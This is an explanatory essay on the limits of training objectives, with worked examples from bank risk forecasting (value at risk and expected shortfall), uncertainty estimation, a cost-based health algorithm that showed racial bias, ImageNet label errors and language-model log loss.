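Tasks with several objectives run into a similar difficulty. Suppose a robot has ten hours to guard two wings of a building, and its owner judges it by whichever wing gets less attention. The best plan is five hours in each. If the reward is *a* per hour in one wing and *b* per hour in the other, the even split gets 5*a* + 5*b*. Spending all ten hours in one wing gets 10*a* or 10*b*, and the larger of these is always at least 5*a* + 5*b*, so no choice of *a* and *b* makes the even split the only best plan.

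A defender of the reward hypothesis can answer both examples by adding to the description of the situation. If it includes the running total of coins, the owner can give a single reward at the end, say 0 for no coins, 3 for one and 4 for two, so that the certain coin earns 3 and the gamble earns 2 on average. If it includes the hours spent in each wing, the owner can base the final reward on the smaller number. This seems a fair reply, since Sutton does not specify in the hypothesis what a situation may include. The agent then gets no reward until the end, which makes learning harder, though programs have learned Go under the same condition.

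Modal tasks, such as "Never get into a place from which you could not return to base", depend on what could happen as well as on what does. A robot might enter such a place and never try to leave, so its actual history would contain no failed attempt. In a single known building, the owner can again write a suitable reward by working out where the dead ends are and attaching a penalty to each. In an unfamiliar building, the owner cannot write this reward in advance, since the same doorway might be safe in one floor plan and a trap in another. Abel and colleagues prove a related result for tasks in general, that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to state the task as a reward function.

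## Forecasting bank losses: a quantity no single loss function elicits

Regulators require a bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies to hold enough capital to absorb bad losses. To set the amount, the bank forecasts how bad its losses could be. No loss function that scores only the number regulators now require has its optimum at the correct forecast. The bank reports just one number and soon learns what it lost, so the task still looks much easier than those that no reward could state.

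### Value at risk and expected shortfall

The older measure is value at risk (VaR), a loss that a portfolio has only a small chance of exceeding. If a portfolio's 99% VaR is £10 million, it has a 1% chance of losing more than that. The newer measure, expected shortfall (ES), is the average loss in the worst cases. The 97.5% ES is the average of the worst 2.5% of losses.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, explains the change in its *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019). The old rules ignored losses with a probability below 1%, which gave banks an incentive to hold positions that were safe in normal conditions but could lose a great deal in rare ones. Suppose a position loses £100 million with probability 0.8% and otherwise loses nothing. Its 99% VaR is zero, and would still be zero if the possible loss were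 £1 billion. Its 97.5% ES is 0.008 × £100 million / 0.025 = £32 million, and grows in proportion to the possible loss.

VaR can also penalise diversification. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) notes that ES is "coherent" and VaR is not. Coherence requires, among other things, that the combined risk of two portfolios never exceed the sum of their separate risks. Two independent positions like the one above each have a VaR of zero, but the chance that at least one fails is 1.6%, so their combined VaR is £100 million. Their combined ES is £64 million, exactly the sum of their separate ES values.

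The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, whose current text took effect in January 2023, requires a bank that uses its own models to compute ES every day at the 97.5% level. The Committee considers this roughly equivalent to the old 99% VaR. For normally distributed losses with mean zero, the two are almost the same, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations, but ES is higher when extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution implies.

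### What a loss function elicits

Suppose a forecaster reports a number r, the outcome is y, and the loss is L(r, y). A quantity is elicitable for a class of distributions if there is a loss function L such that, for every distribution of y in the class, reporting the quantity's true value gives a lower expected loss than any other report.

Squared error, (y − r)², elicits the mean. Its expected value is the variance of y plus (mean − r)², and only the second term depends on the report r, so the best report is the mean. Absolute error, |y − r|, elicits the median. Raising r slightly increases the error for outcomes below r and reduces it by the same amount for outcomes above r, so the best report has half the probability on each side.

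For example, suppose a position loses nothing on two days out of three and £9 million on the third. In £ million, the mean loss is 3 and the median is 0. A forecast of 3 has an expected squared error of 18, compared with 27 for a forecast of 0. The expected absolute errors are 4 and 3, so the forecast of 0 is better on that measure. A model trained on squared error will therefore estimate the mean, while a model trained on absolute error will estimate the median.

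A lopsided version of absolute error elicits VaR. For the 97.5% VaR, each pound by which the outcome exceeds the forecast adds 0.975 to the penalty, and each pound by which it falls short adds 0.025. The average penalty is lowest when outcomes exceed the forecast 2.5% of the time.

*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (Brehmer, 2017) explains that a suitable loss function gives human forecasters a reason to report what they believe if their pay depends on their scores. A trained model at the population optimum outputs, for each input, the number with the lowest expected loss. If no loss function elicits a quantity, no loss makes that quantity the model's unique optimum.

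### The mixture argument

A simple test can show that a quantity is not elicitable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an outcome comes from distribution F or distribution G. For any report, the expected loss under this mixture is halfway between its expected losses under F and G, so a report that is uniquely best for both is also uniquely best for the mixture. If an elicitable quantity has the same value for F and G, it must therefore have that value for the mixture too. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, credit this observation to Kent Osband (1985).

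No single loss function elicits variance. An outcome certain to be 0 has variance 0, and so does one certain to be 1. An even mixture of the two is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and has variance 0.25. But any loss function that makes 0 the best report for both certain outcomes also makes 0 the best report for the mixture.

Expected shortfall fails too. To keep the numbers simple, this example averages over the worst half of cases instead of the worst 2.5%. Portfolio A is certain to lose 1. Portfolio B loses 0 with probability 0.75 and 2 with probability 0.25. The worst half of B's cases contains all the losses of 2 and an equal share of zeros, so its shortfall is 1, the same as A's.

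Their even mixture loses 0 with probability 0.375, 1 with probability 0.5 and 2 with probability 0.125. Its worst half consists of all the losses of 2 and enough losses of 1 to make up the remaining 0.375. The shortfall is

(0.125 × 2 + 0.375 × 1) / 0.5 = 1.25.

The mixture's shortfall is higher than 1 because its worst half contains losses of 1 from A in place of the zeros in B's worst half. The same problem arises at the 97.5% level that regulators use. If B instead loses 2 with probability 1.25% and otherwise nothing, A and B again both have a shortfall of 1, and their mixture again has a shortfall of 1.25.

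The argument requires the mixture to be a distribution that the forecaster might face. If losses were always normal with a standard deviation of 1, the 97.5% shortfall would always be the mean plus 2.34, and squared error could elicit it if 2.34 were subtracted from the forecast before scoring. But banks don't know the shape of their loss distribution in advance, so they need a loss function that works for a wide class of distributions.

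### Asking for two numbers

Variance can be elicited indirectly by having the forecaster report the mean of y and the mean of y², both of which squared error elicits. The variance is the second minus the square of the first. The correct reports for the two certain outcomes are now different, (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the mixture argument no longer applies. For the mixture, the report is (0.5, 0.5), which gives the correct variance of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

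In *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015; journal version 2016), Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel found a similar fix for expected shortfall by proving that it is elicitable together with VaR. In the worst-half example, portfolio A has a VaR of 1 and portfolio B has a VaR of 0, so the correct reports for the two again differ.

The loss function starts from a way of writing shortfall as an average. Let V be the reported VaR, E the reported shortfall and α the share of worst cases, and define

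C = V + max(y − V, 0) / α.

Raising V by a small amount adds that amount to C, but subtracts 1/α times that amount whenever the loss exceeds V. The average of C is therefore lowest when V is the true VaR, the level that losses exceed with probability α. That lowest average is the expected shortfall. For the mixture of A and B, the average is 1.25 at V = 1, compared with 1.5 at V = 0 and 2 at V = 2.

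It remains to get the forecaster to report this average as E without disturbing the choice of V. Squared error between C and E would disturb it, since a V above any possible loss makes C constant, and the forecaster could then match it perfectly. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give a family of losses that work. In one of them, rewritten here for losses instead of returns, the forecaster's loss is the lopsided absolute error for VaR plus

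e^(−E) · (C − E − 1).

If C has average c, the expected value of this term is lowest at E = c. Because e^(−E) is positive, a lower average C always reduces the loss, so the forecaster still does best by choosing the V that minimises the average of C. The best report is therefore the true VaR and the true shortfall.

"Not elicitable" means only that no loss on the shortfall report alone has the true shortfall as its unique optimum. A model can still learn to forecast the shortfall, because a bank can train it on the loss for the pair of VaR and shortfall and ignore its VaR output. At the population optimum, the model gives the correct shortfall for the information it has, and a human risk officer with the same information could not do better.

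Getting close to that optimum is difficult, because only about six of every 250 trading days fall in the worst 2.5%. The Basel rules also require the bank to estimate what its present portfolio's shortfall would be in a period of stress, using the worst twelve months in a record that goes back at least to 2007. Outcomes on ordinary days come from a different distribution, so a model that minimised the joint loss on them would produce the wrong number for the regulator, even though the loss elicits shortfall.

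### The dispute over checking banks' models

Regulators check a bank's model by backtesting, which compares its past forecasts with the results that followed. When the Basel Committee proposed adopting ES, critics argued that nobody could backtest it. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) argued more narrowly that one way to backtest VaR, comparing a model's average loss with a benchmark model's, isn't available for ES because no loss function defines the forecasting error.

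The regulators said that continuing to test VaR was enough. Carver's *Back-testing expected shortfall*, in Risk magazine, reported the objection that this leaves out the tail, which was the main reason for the change to ES. Two models can give the same VaR while one predicts losses beyond it ten times as large, and a test of VaR alone cannot distinguish them. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) proposes testing VaR at several levels at once as a compromise. This is a reasonable stand-in because ES is the average of VaR over all the levels beyond the cut-off.

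Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting cleared up much of the dispute by separating two questions. The first is whether one model's forecasts are correct. A regulator can test this by working out how some statistic would behave if they were, and rejecting the model when the observed value is too unlikely. Such a test does not require elicitability, as Carlo Acerbi, Balázs Székely and Mark Davis had already pointed out. The second question is which of two models is better. Answering it does require a suitable loss function, and the joint loss for value at risk and ES provides one. The critics were therefore right that ES on its own cannot support such a comparison, but wrong if they concluded that ES forecasts could not be checked.

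A simulation of 250 trading days, repeated 10,000 times, shows why the second question matters. Each day's return was drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean that changed daily. A simplistic model used only the distribution of returns over all days, so it reported the same 97.5% shortfall, 3.31, every day. An informed model used each day's mean and reported 2.34 minus that mean.

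When the bank used the informed model and the regulator's standard was the simplistic one, two traditional tests and two comparative tests gave similar results, passing the bank's model in 87% to 94% of runs. When the roles were reversed, the traditional tests accepted the simplistic model even though a better one was available. Its forecasts were correct for the information it used, like the decisions of a spam filter that makes the best possible use of the subject line alone. Only a test that compares the two models can show that the other one used more information.

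The Basel Committee's 2019 note describes backtesting as a check that a model's risk estimate is conservative enough to cover the losses that occur. Trading desks whose models fail have to use a standard formula. Fissler and colleagues object to this rule because the formula might fail the same test or be worse than the model it replaces. They suggest that banks could instead have to show that their models beat the standard one, much as drug makers have to show that a new drug beats an existing treatment. The regulator would still have to choose a loss function, because many loss functions elicit value at risk and expected shortfall together, and they can rank two imperfect models differently.

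### The most likely value

Some forecasters report the mode, the most likely value. The Bank of England's Inflation Report gave it alongside the mean and the median. For outcomes that can take only separate values, such as the number of defaults in a year, a loss of 0 for a correct report and 1 for an incorrect one elicits the mode. For a continuous quantity such as inflation, the mode is the point where the probability density is highest. Every exact value then has probability zero, so the same loss is almost surely 1 whatever the forecaster reports.

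Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) proved in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* that the mode is not elicitable, even if every density in the class is continuous and has only one peak. The mixture argument cannot show this, because two densities with their highest peak in the same place have a mixture that peaks there too. Suppose some loss did elicit the mode. Take a density that is nearly flat over an interval with a slight peak at x, and another that is nearly flat over the same interval with a slight peak at z. The loss has to favour x for the first and z for the second. As the peaks shrink, both densities approach the same flat one, so in the limit x and z must have equal expected losses. This holds for every interval that contains both points. The paper shows that the loss must then be the same for all reports, except on a negligible set of outcomes, so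 it cannot favour the true mode.

The mode also cannot be computed from several elicitable numbers, at least within the class of quantities that Dearborn and Frongillo studied. They allow any finite list of elicitable numbers that are also "identifiable", meaning that some averages equal zero only at the right values. The mean qualifies because it is the only r for which y − r averages zero. If the mode could be computed from k such numbers, any two densities with the same k numbers would have the same mode. But consider a density with more than k separate bumps of nearly equal height. The k averages depend linearly on the heights, so with more heights than equations, the heights can change without changing any of the k numbers. Since the bumps are nearly equal, this change can make a different one the tallest, which changes the mode.

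The numbers must be identifiable because a single real number can in principle encode an entire distribution. Without this restriction, every quantity would count as indirectly elicitable from one number, though not in any usable way.

A common substitute for the mode is the midpoint of whichever interval of a fixed width contains the most probability. This midpoint can be elicited with a loss of 1 when the outcome is more than half the interval's width from the report, and 0 otherwise. But for a density with two peaks, Claudio Heinrich found that estimates from samples landed nearer the higher peak in at most 438 of 1,000 trials at every width he tried. Dearborn and Frongillo point out that for narrow intervals the true midpoint is very close to the higher peak, so the failure comes from estimating it with too little data. A forecaster who needs the mode can instead estimate the whole distribution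 with the log loss and find its highest peak, although a small error in the density can move that peak a long way.

### How much a model does not know

A model can also output an estimate of how uncertain its own probabilities are. Suppose one model is trained on 10 tosses of a coin, 7 of them heads, and another on 10,000 tosses of a different coin, 7,000 of them heads. Both might forecast heads with probability 70%, but the first forecast is based on much less evidence. Researchers call the randomness of the toss itself aleatoric uncertainty, and uncertainty about the coin's chance of heads epistemic uncertainty. To express epistemic uncertainty, a model can output a second-order prediction, which is a distribution over the coin's possible chances of heads. This distribution should be wide for the first model and narrow for the second.

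One proposal was to train such models by averaging an ordinary loss over the second-order prediction. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) showed that this rewards false certainty. With squared error, the average loss equals the loss of the mean forecast plus the variance of the second-order prediction, so expressing any uncertainty about the chance raises the loss. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the loss is lowest when the model is completely certain that the chance of heads is 70%, and the same is true after 7,000 heads in 10,000. Other proposals add a penalty for too much certainty, but then the reported uncertainty about the chance depends partly on the weight the designer gives the penalty.

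In a second paper, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss could do better. They assume that the loss compares a second-order prediction with a single outcome, and that a truthful report should have the lowest expected loss according to the model's own beliefs. Their conclusion is that there "seems to be no" such loss. The core of the problem takes only a few lines to show. Let m be the average chance of heads under the model's true beliefs. The expected loss of a report R is

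m · L(R, heads) + (1 − m) · L(R, tails).

A model's beliefs affect the expected loss of a report only through m. A model that assigns probability 1 to the coin being fair has m = ½, and so does a model that assigns probability ½ to the coin having two heads and ½ to it having two tails. Every report therefore has the same expected loss for both models. Since the models' truthful reports differ, those reports cannot each be uniquely best. This is the mixture argument applied to beliefs about the coin.

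Their theorems aim to rule out even losses under which a truthful report only ties for best, provided the loss meets one of two conditions. For classification, the first is that the loss varies almost continuously with the report and is lower exactly when the report gives the actual outcome a higher average probability. The second is that, for some outcome, one report gets a lower loss than another despite giving that outcome a lower average probability, and the losses for the other outcomes meet a further condition. These two cases do not cover every possible loss, as the paper acknowledges.

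The first theorem also seems to claim too much. With two outcomes, squared error on the report's average probability meets the first condition, and a truthful report does tie for best. But it ties with every other report that has the same average, so the loss still gives the model no reason to reveal its ignorance. (Examiners who give no credit for "I don't know" also encourage false confidence, but they can fix that by changing the marks.)

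Bengs and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the lack of a true second-order distribution to learn from, since the coin has one fixed chance of heads. They conclude that learning about one's own ignorance has to be Bayesian, which means starting with an initial distribution of belief, called a prior, and updating it on the data. If the prior treats all chances of heads as equally likely, the standard deviation of the model's beliefs is about 13 percentage points after 7 heads in 10 tosses and about half a point after 7,000 in 10,000. With a prior equivalent to 50 heads and 50 tails, it would be about 5 points after the same 10 tosses. Both models could be reporting their beliefs faithfully, and we can't tell from any record of coin tosses which prior was right.

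Another way around the theorem is to change the data. Imagine one bag of fair coins and another in which half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. You can't tell the bags apart by tossing each coin once, since both give heads half the time. You can if you toss each coin twice, because the two results agree half the time for the first bag and always for the second. From these paired tosses, a model learns how much the chance of heads varies among coins it can't tell apart. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) sets a standard that requires a second-order prediction to match the real mixture of probabilities within a group of inputs.

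*Position* (2025), whose subtitle calls existing methods "fundamentally incomplete", lists five sources of epistemic uncertainty, including the limits of the model class and bias in its estimates. Bias is especially hard to detect because if every retrained copy of a model makes the same error, their agreement can be mistaken for knowledge. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies that second-order predictions can be trusted locally if they satisfy a condition it calls epistemic calibration. But it also proves that the spread of such a prediction cannot include the bias, which supports much of the original objection.

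In other work, models report a set of plausible probability distributions instead of a distribution over them. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) reviews proofs that no continuous scoring rule for such sets can have all the desirable properties, including a strict incentive for honesty. It partly avoids these results, but notes that they still apply to deterministic approaches.

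Bengs and colleagues ruled out any loss on one second-order report and one outcome that makes the truthful report uniquely best, and none of these replies provides one. The same obstacle applies to people. Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of a stroke at 30% but thinks it could be anywhere from 10% to 60%. Whether the patient has a stroke cannot show if the range honestly reflected what the doctor knew. The impossibility result therefore gives no reason to expect models to be worse than people at judging their own ignorance, but it rules out training models to judge it with a score on single outcomes alone.

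## Predicting health-care costs in place of medical need

Squared error elicits a patient's expected medical bill, unlike expected shortfall, which no loss function elicits on its own. Insurers also already record what each patient costs. The problem is the label, the recorded answer that the loss compares with the model's output. Hospitals wanted to know who would be ill, but the model's training labels showed whose care had been expensive. The theory of surrogate losses doesn't help, because it assumes that the labels are right.

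### How hospitals used the score

Many US health systems run high-risk care management programmes for patients with complex illnesses. Enrolled patients get dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments, so places are expensive and limited. Ideally the places would go to the people who would gain most from them, but it is hard to estimate how much the programme would change each patient's health. Health systems therefore assume that the sickest patients gain most, and they buy algorithms to predict who those patients will be. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year.

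In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. They worked with a large academic hospital and had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured. They also had data on the patients' later health and the algorithm's inputs, scores and training objective, which outside researchers can seldom get for a commercial product.

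The algorithm takes a year of a patient's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. It predicts the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It asked doctors to consider enrolling patients whose scores were above the 55th percentile.

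### Equal scores, unequal illness

The researchers measured illness by counting each patient's active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, so they also looked at blood pressure and laboratory tests. Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

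The researchers then simulated a correction by swapping white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the size of the disparity, but a retrained algorithm could not be expected to match it, because the swaps relied on information about illness that the hospital only observed later.

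### Why a better prediction of cost would not have helped

Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. They had fewer planned operations and specialist visits, and more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference to barriers such as transport and work, to lower trust in the health system, and to how doctors treat Black patients.

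An invented example shows how this changes the ranking. Two equally ill groups have 60 patients each. In each group, ten patients have one chronic condition, ten have two, and so on up to six. Each condition leads to $2,000 of care a year in the first group but $1,400 in the second, where care is harder to get. The programme has 40 places.

| Conditions | Yearly cost, first group | Yearly cost, second group |
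|---|---|---|
| 6 | $12,000 | $8,400 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $5,600 |

If places went to the sickest people, the 20 people in each group with five or six conditions would get them. A perfect cost predictor instead gives places to the people with the highest costs first, those at $12,000, then $10,000, $8,400 and $8,000. It picks 30 people from the first group and 10 from the second, so ten people in the first group with four conditions take places from ten in the second with five. The predictor's loss is already zero, so more data or training would not correct this.

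A model that predicts costs less accurately can select patients better. Suppose a model receives each patient's number of conditions but nothing that distinguishes the groups. Under squared error, its best prediction is $1,700 per condition. That is wrong for every patient, but it ranks them exactly by illness, so all 40 places are filled correctly. The commercial algorithm did not receive race, but past costs can give a model much the same information, since patients who got little care last year will often get little next year.

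*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) compared a simple model with a complex one, both trained to predict future costs on the synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues released in place of the real records. The simple model identified more of the patients with high needs at every programme size. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Ramamurthy (2019) found the same kind of bias in models that they trained on a nationally representative US survey, so the problem is not limited to one hospital.

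### What happened with other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three models in the same way on different labels. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients, from records held back from training, whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

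| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, though all three did reasonably well on the others. The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but a developer who looked only at overall accuracy might think it hardly mattered.

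The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and the training method the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some of that improvement is expected because the new label includes health, and it doesn't show that patients ended up healthier.

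Diagnoses are an imperfect label too. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that learned to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes. The model underestimated the risk of diabetes for every group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. People who rarely see a doctor can have diabetes without being diagnosed, so a count of recorded conditions probably still misses some medical need.

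The hospital's actual enrolment allows a rough comparison with human decisions. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and these patients had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions. If the same number of places had gone to the patients with the highest predicted costs, those patients would have had 4.7% of the conditions. The patients with the worst predicted health would have had 7.6%. On this measure, even the model trained to predict costs, the wrong label, did better than the enrolment process, although slightly fewer of the patients it chose would have been Black (17.2% against 19.2%). A biased proxy can therefore pass a crude test of human-level performance. The comparison is unfair to the doctors, however, because they were responding to the algorithm's scores and because enrolment also depended on factors such as which practice a patient attended.

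### The case for predicting cost

UnitedHealth Group, which owns the algorithm's maker, Optum, defended the product by saying that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) quotes this defence and reports that New York regulators told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

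There are reasonable grounds for using cost as a target. Insurance claims record it for every patient in the same units, whereas health has many dimensions and no agreed single measure. The Society of Actuaries used cost prediction to judge the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms. Cost also matters to whoever pays. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that some developers want to find expensive patients in order to reduce spending. For an insurer setting next year's budget, the task is to predict cost, so the objection about need doesn't apply.

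But the hospital was choosing patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that such programmes work mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a payer that cares only about money should therefore prefer avoidable cost to total cost as the label, and in the experiment predicting avoidable cost also selected more Black patients. A forecast of a patient's bill doesn't measure how much the programme would save on that patient, which is what the payer would most like to know.

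Optum also called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, saying that the cost model was only one element in the decision and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. The enrolment records give this limited support. The patients enrolled were 19.2% Black. Choosing at random within each band of the score would have made that 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band would have made it 26.9%, so doctors could have corrected much more of the disparity than they did.

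### Finding a bad label, and working without a good one

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare cost with health because a hospital gave them data on both. More recent papers propose easier checks. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* introduces a method called AEquity and applies it to the same three labels. The paper reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, was enough to identify the least biased label. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a test for a finished model. After recalibration for each outcome, the model's scores should predict the intended outcome better than they predict something they are not meant to measure, such as a sensitive attribute. A model that fails has a problem, but passing does not show that the intended outcome was the right one to choose.

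For some public decisions, there is no better label to switch to. Courts use forecasts of reoffending from models trained on arrests, because nobody has a complete record of offences. If police are more likely to arrest people from one group for the same behaviour, a perfect forecast of arrest will overstate how often that group offends. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) treats this and the health-care case as the same problem, a gap between the recorded outcome and the ideal target.

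*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) suggests changing the inputs when the label can't be replaced. Experts write criteria relevant to the real outcome, and the model predicts from those criteria alone. The paper recommends this over correcting the training objective, which requires strong assumptions about how the bias entered the labels. The approach resembles the invented cost model that could not distinguish the two groups. But it depends heavily on the experts, and bias can survive if their criteria also reveal who gets care.

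### When people supply the labels

The labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, can also differ from what the task asks for, which is to say what a photograph shows. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that the original annotators saw one proposed label and said whether it was valid, instead of choosing among all the classes. The proposal usually came from the search that had found the photograph, so a picture of a desk might be labelled only "computer mouse".

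The usual human benchmark for image recognition is one trained person's agreement with the original labels, reported in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). That person practised on a few hundred images, then labelled 1,500 test images with up to five guesses each, and was wrong on 5.1% of them. Early in 2015, researchers at Microsoft reported a network with an error rate of 4.94%, and claims of "superhuman" image recognition followed.

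Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators review all 50,000 images in the validation set, which researchers use for testing. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show none of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images show more than one class. One snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" turned out to be a sidewinder, which they confirmed by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

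Without the images that have no valid class, 48,114 remain, and the original label is wrong on 4,150 of them, so a person who never made a mistake could agree with at most 91.4% of the original labels. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, agrees with 91.3% even though it does make mistakes, with an accuracy of only 91.4% on the new labels. It matched the original label on about 43,940 images. Among the images whose original label was valid, it gave an acceptable answer on only about 42,570, so at least 1,370 of its matches were with labels that the new annotators rejected. With 1,000 classes to choose from, chance can't explain that many. The network has learned some of the labellers' mistakes, and by repeating such mistakes a model could outscore a person who was always right.

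GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, gained more from the correction, rising from 72.5% to 77.6%. On images with one valid class and a wrong original label, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 36% for EVA-02, although EVA-02 was well ahead overall.

A model can become more accurate than the labels it is trained on. Suppose 80% of sidewinder photographs have the right label and the rest have wrong ones scattered over many classes, with nothing in the pictures to show which are wrong. The model with the lowest log loss gives "sidewinder" a probability of 80%, so its first choice is right every time. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new human labels and found that the original labels were no longer the best predictors of the new ones. Recent models had also improved much less on the new labels than on the old, which suggests that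 some of the apparent progress came from learning the quirks of the labelling procedure. Errors of that kind follow a pattern that a model can learn, as the shortfall in Black patients' spending does, so the model with the lowest loss reproduces them.

*When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) rescored the best human labeller from an earlier study on 1,000 images, accepting any valid class. This person scored 97.4%, and two models still scored higher. The person was slightly ahead of the models on objects, with 99.0%, but scored 95.4% on living things, where the classes include many similar species and breeds. The models therefore beat one well-trained person on a test that rewards knowledge of animals.

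Even corrected labels depend on judgement. Earlier relabelling projects found more than one class in 11% to 21.6% of images, while Volkov and colleagues found 33.3%, partly because the projects had different rules about what to label. In a related study, annotators reviewed difficult images where GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs, and in about half the cases they accepted its answer or added it to their own.

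## Predicting the next word of human text

Language models need no annotators for most of their training, because the right answer at each point in a document is whatever the author wrote next. Engineers divide the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to assign a high probability to each token based on the tokens before it. They call this stage pretraining, and later stages turn the result into a chatbot. The objective is the log loss, which is easy to compute on any text and is lowest on average when the model predicts the true probabilities. It is less clear how well a model that reached this minimum would do the things people want from it, such as answering questions correctly.

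### What the lowest possible loss would produce

Let P be the distribution of human documents and Q the model's distribution. The model's probability for a whole document x is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the log loss on the document is the sum of the losses on its tokens. For any document,

−log Q(x) = −log P(x) + log(P(x)/Q(x)).

Averaging both sides over human documents gives

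average log loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q).

As with the spam filter, the loss is the sum of the divergence and a floor that no model can reduce. Here the floor is H(P), the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is even to someone who knows its distribution exactly. With natural logarithms, all these quantities are measured in nats.

Since the divergence is zero only when Q equals P, the global optimum of the population loss is the distribution of the text itself. A program that draws tokens one at a time from this optimum writes every kind of document as often as people do, including the bad ones. Given the start of a document, it continues in the ways that human documents with that start continue. (For a prompt that no human document would contain, the loss leaves its behaviour open.)

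An engineer cannot tell from the loss how close a model is to this optimum, because nobody knows the entropy of human text. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains that any predictor's loss gives an upper limit on the entropy, but no general method gives a lower limit. For example, a long run of digits from deep inside π looks random, yet a short program can predict every digit. A widely used fit to the losses of many models estimates the entropy of internet text at 1.69 nats per token. Liu calculates that, if this estimate is right, GPT-4's loss was about 0.14 nats per token above the entropy.

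### How long a judge would take to notice

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, turned the decomposition into an argument about human-level performance. They assume that "indistinguishability implies competence", meaning that if an expert with any tools and unlimited time cannot tell a model's work from that of skilled people, the model must be at least as competent as those people. The converse is false, since a Go program can play very well and still be easy to tell from a human. A model can therefore reach human-level performance on a task before its loss is low enough to make its work indistinguishable from a person's.

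A model can't imitate people perfectly, so they ask how much output a judge would have to read to tell it from a person. In their chess example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to distinguish a model from another grandmaster. Most games are shorter, so the model probably plays at about grandmaster level.

The number of tokens needed to tell the model's text from a person's follows from the KL divergence. An ideal judge, who knows both the human distribution P and the model's distribution Q, starts with even odds on whether the text comes from the model or from a person. Each token multiplies the odds in favour of the model by the ratio of its probability under Q to its probability under P, so the log odds change by the logarithm of that ratio. On average, they move towards the truth by the KL divergence per token.

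A judge who wants 99% confidence stops when the odds reach 99 to 1 either way, which means log odds of plus or minus log 99, or 4.595. The judge will be right 99% of the time and wrong 1% of the time, so the average distance moved towards the truth is

0.99 × 4.595 − 0.01 × 4.595 = 4.50.

This total equals the average number of tokens times the average movement per token, so

tokens needed ≈ 4.5 / (KL divergence per token).

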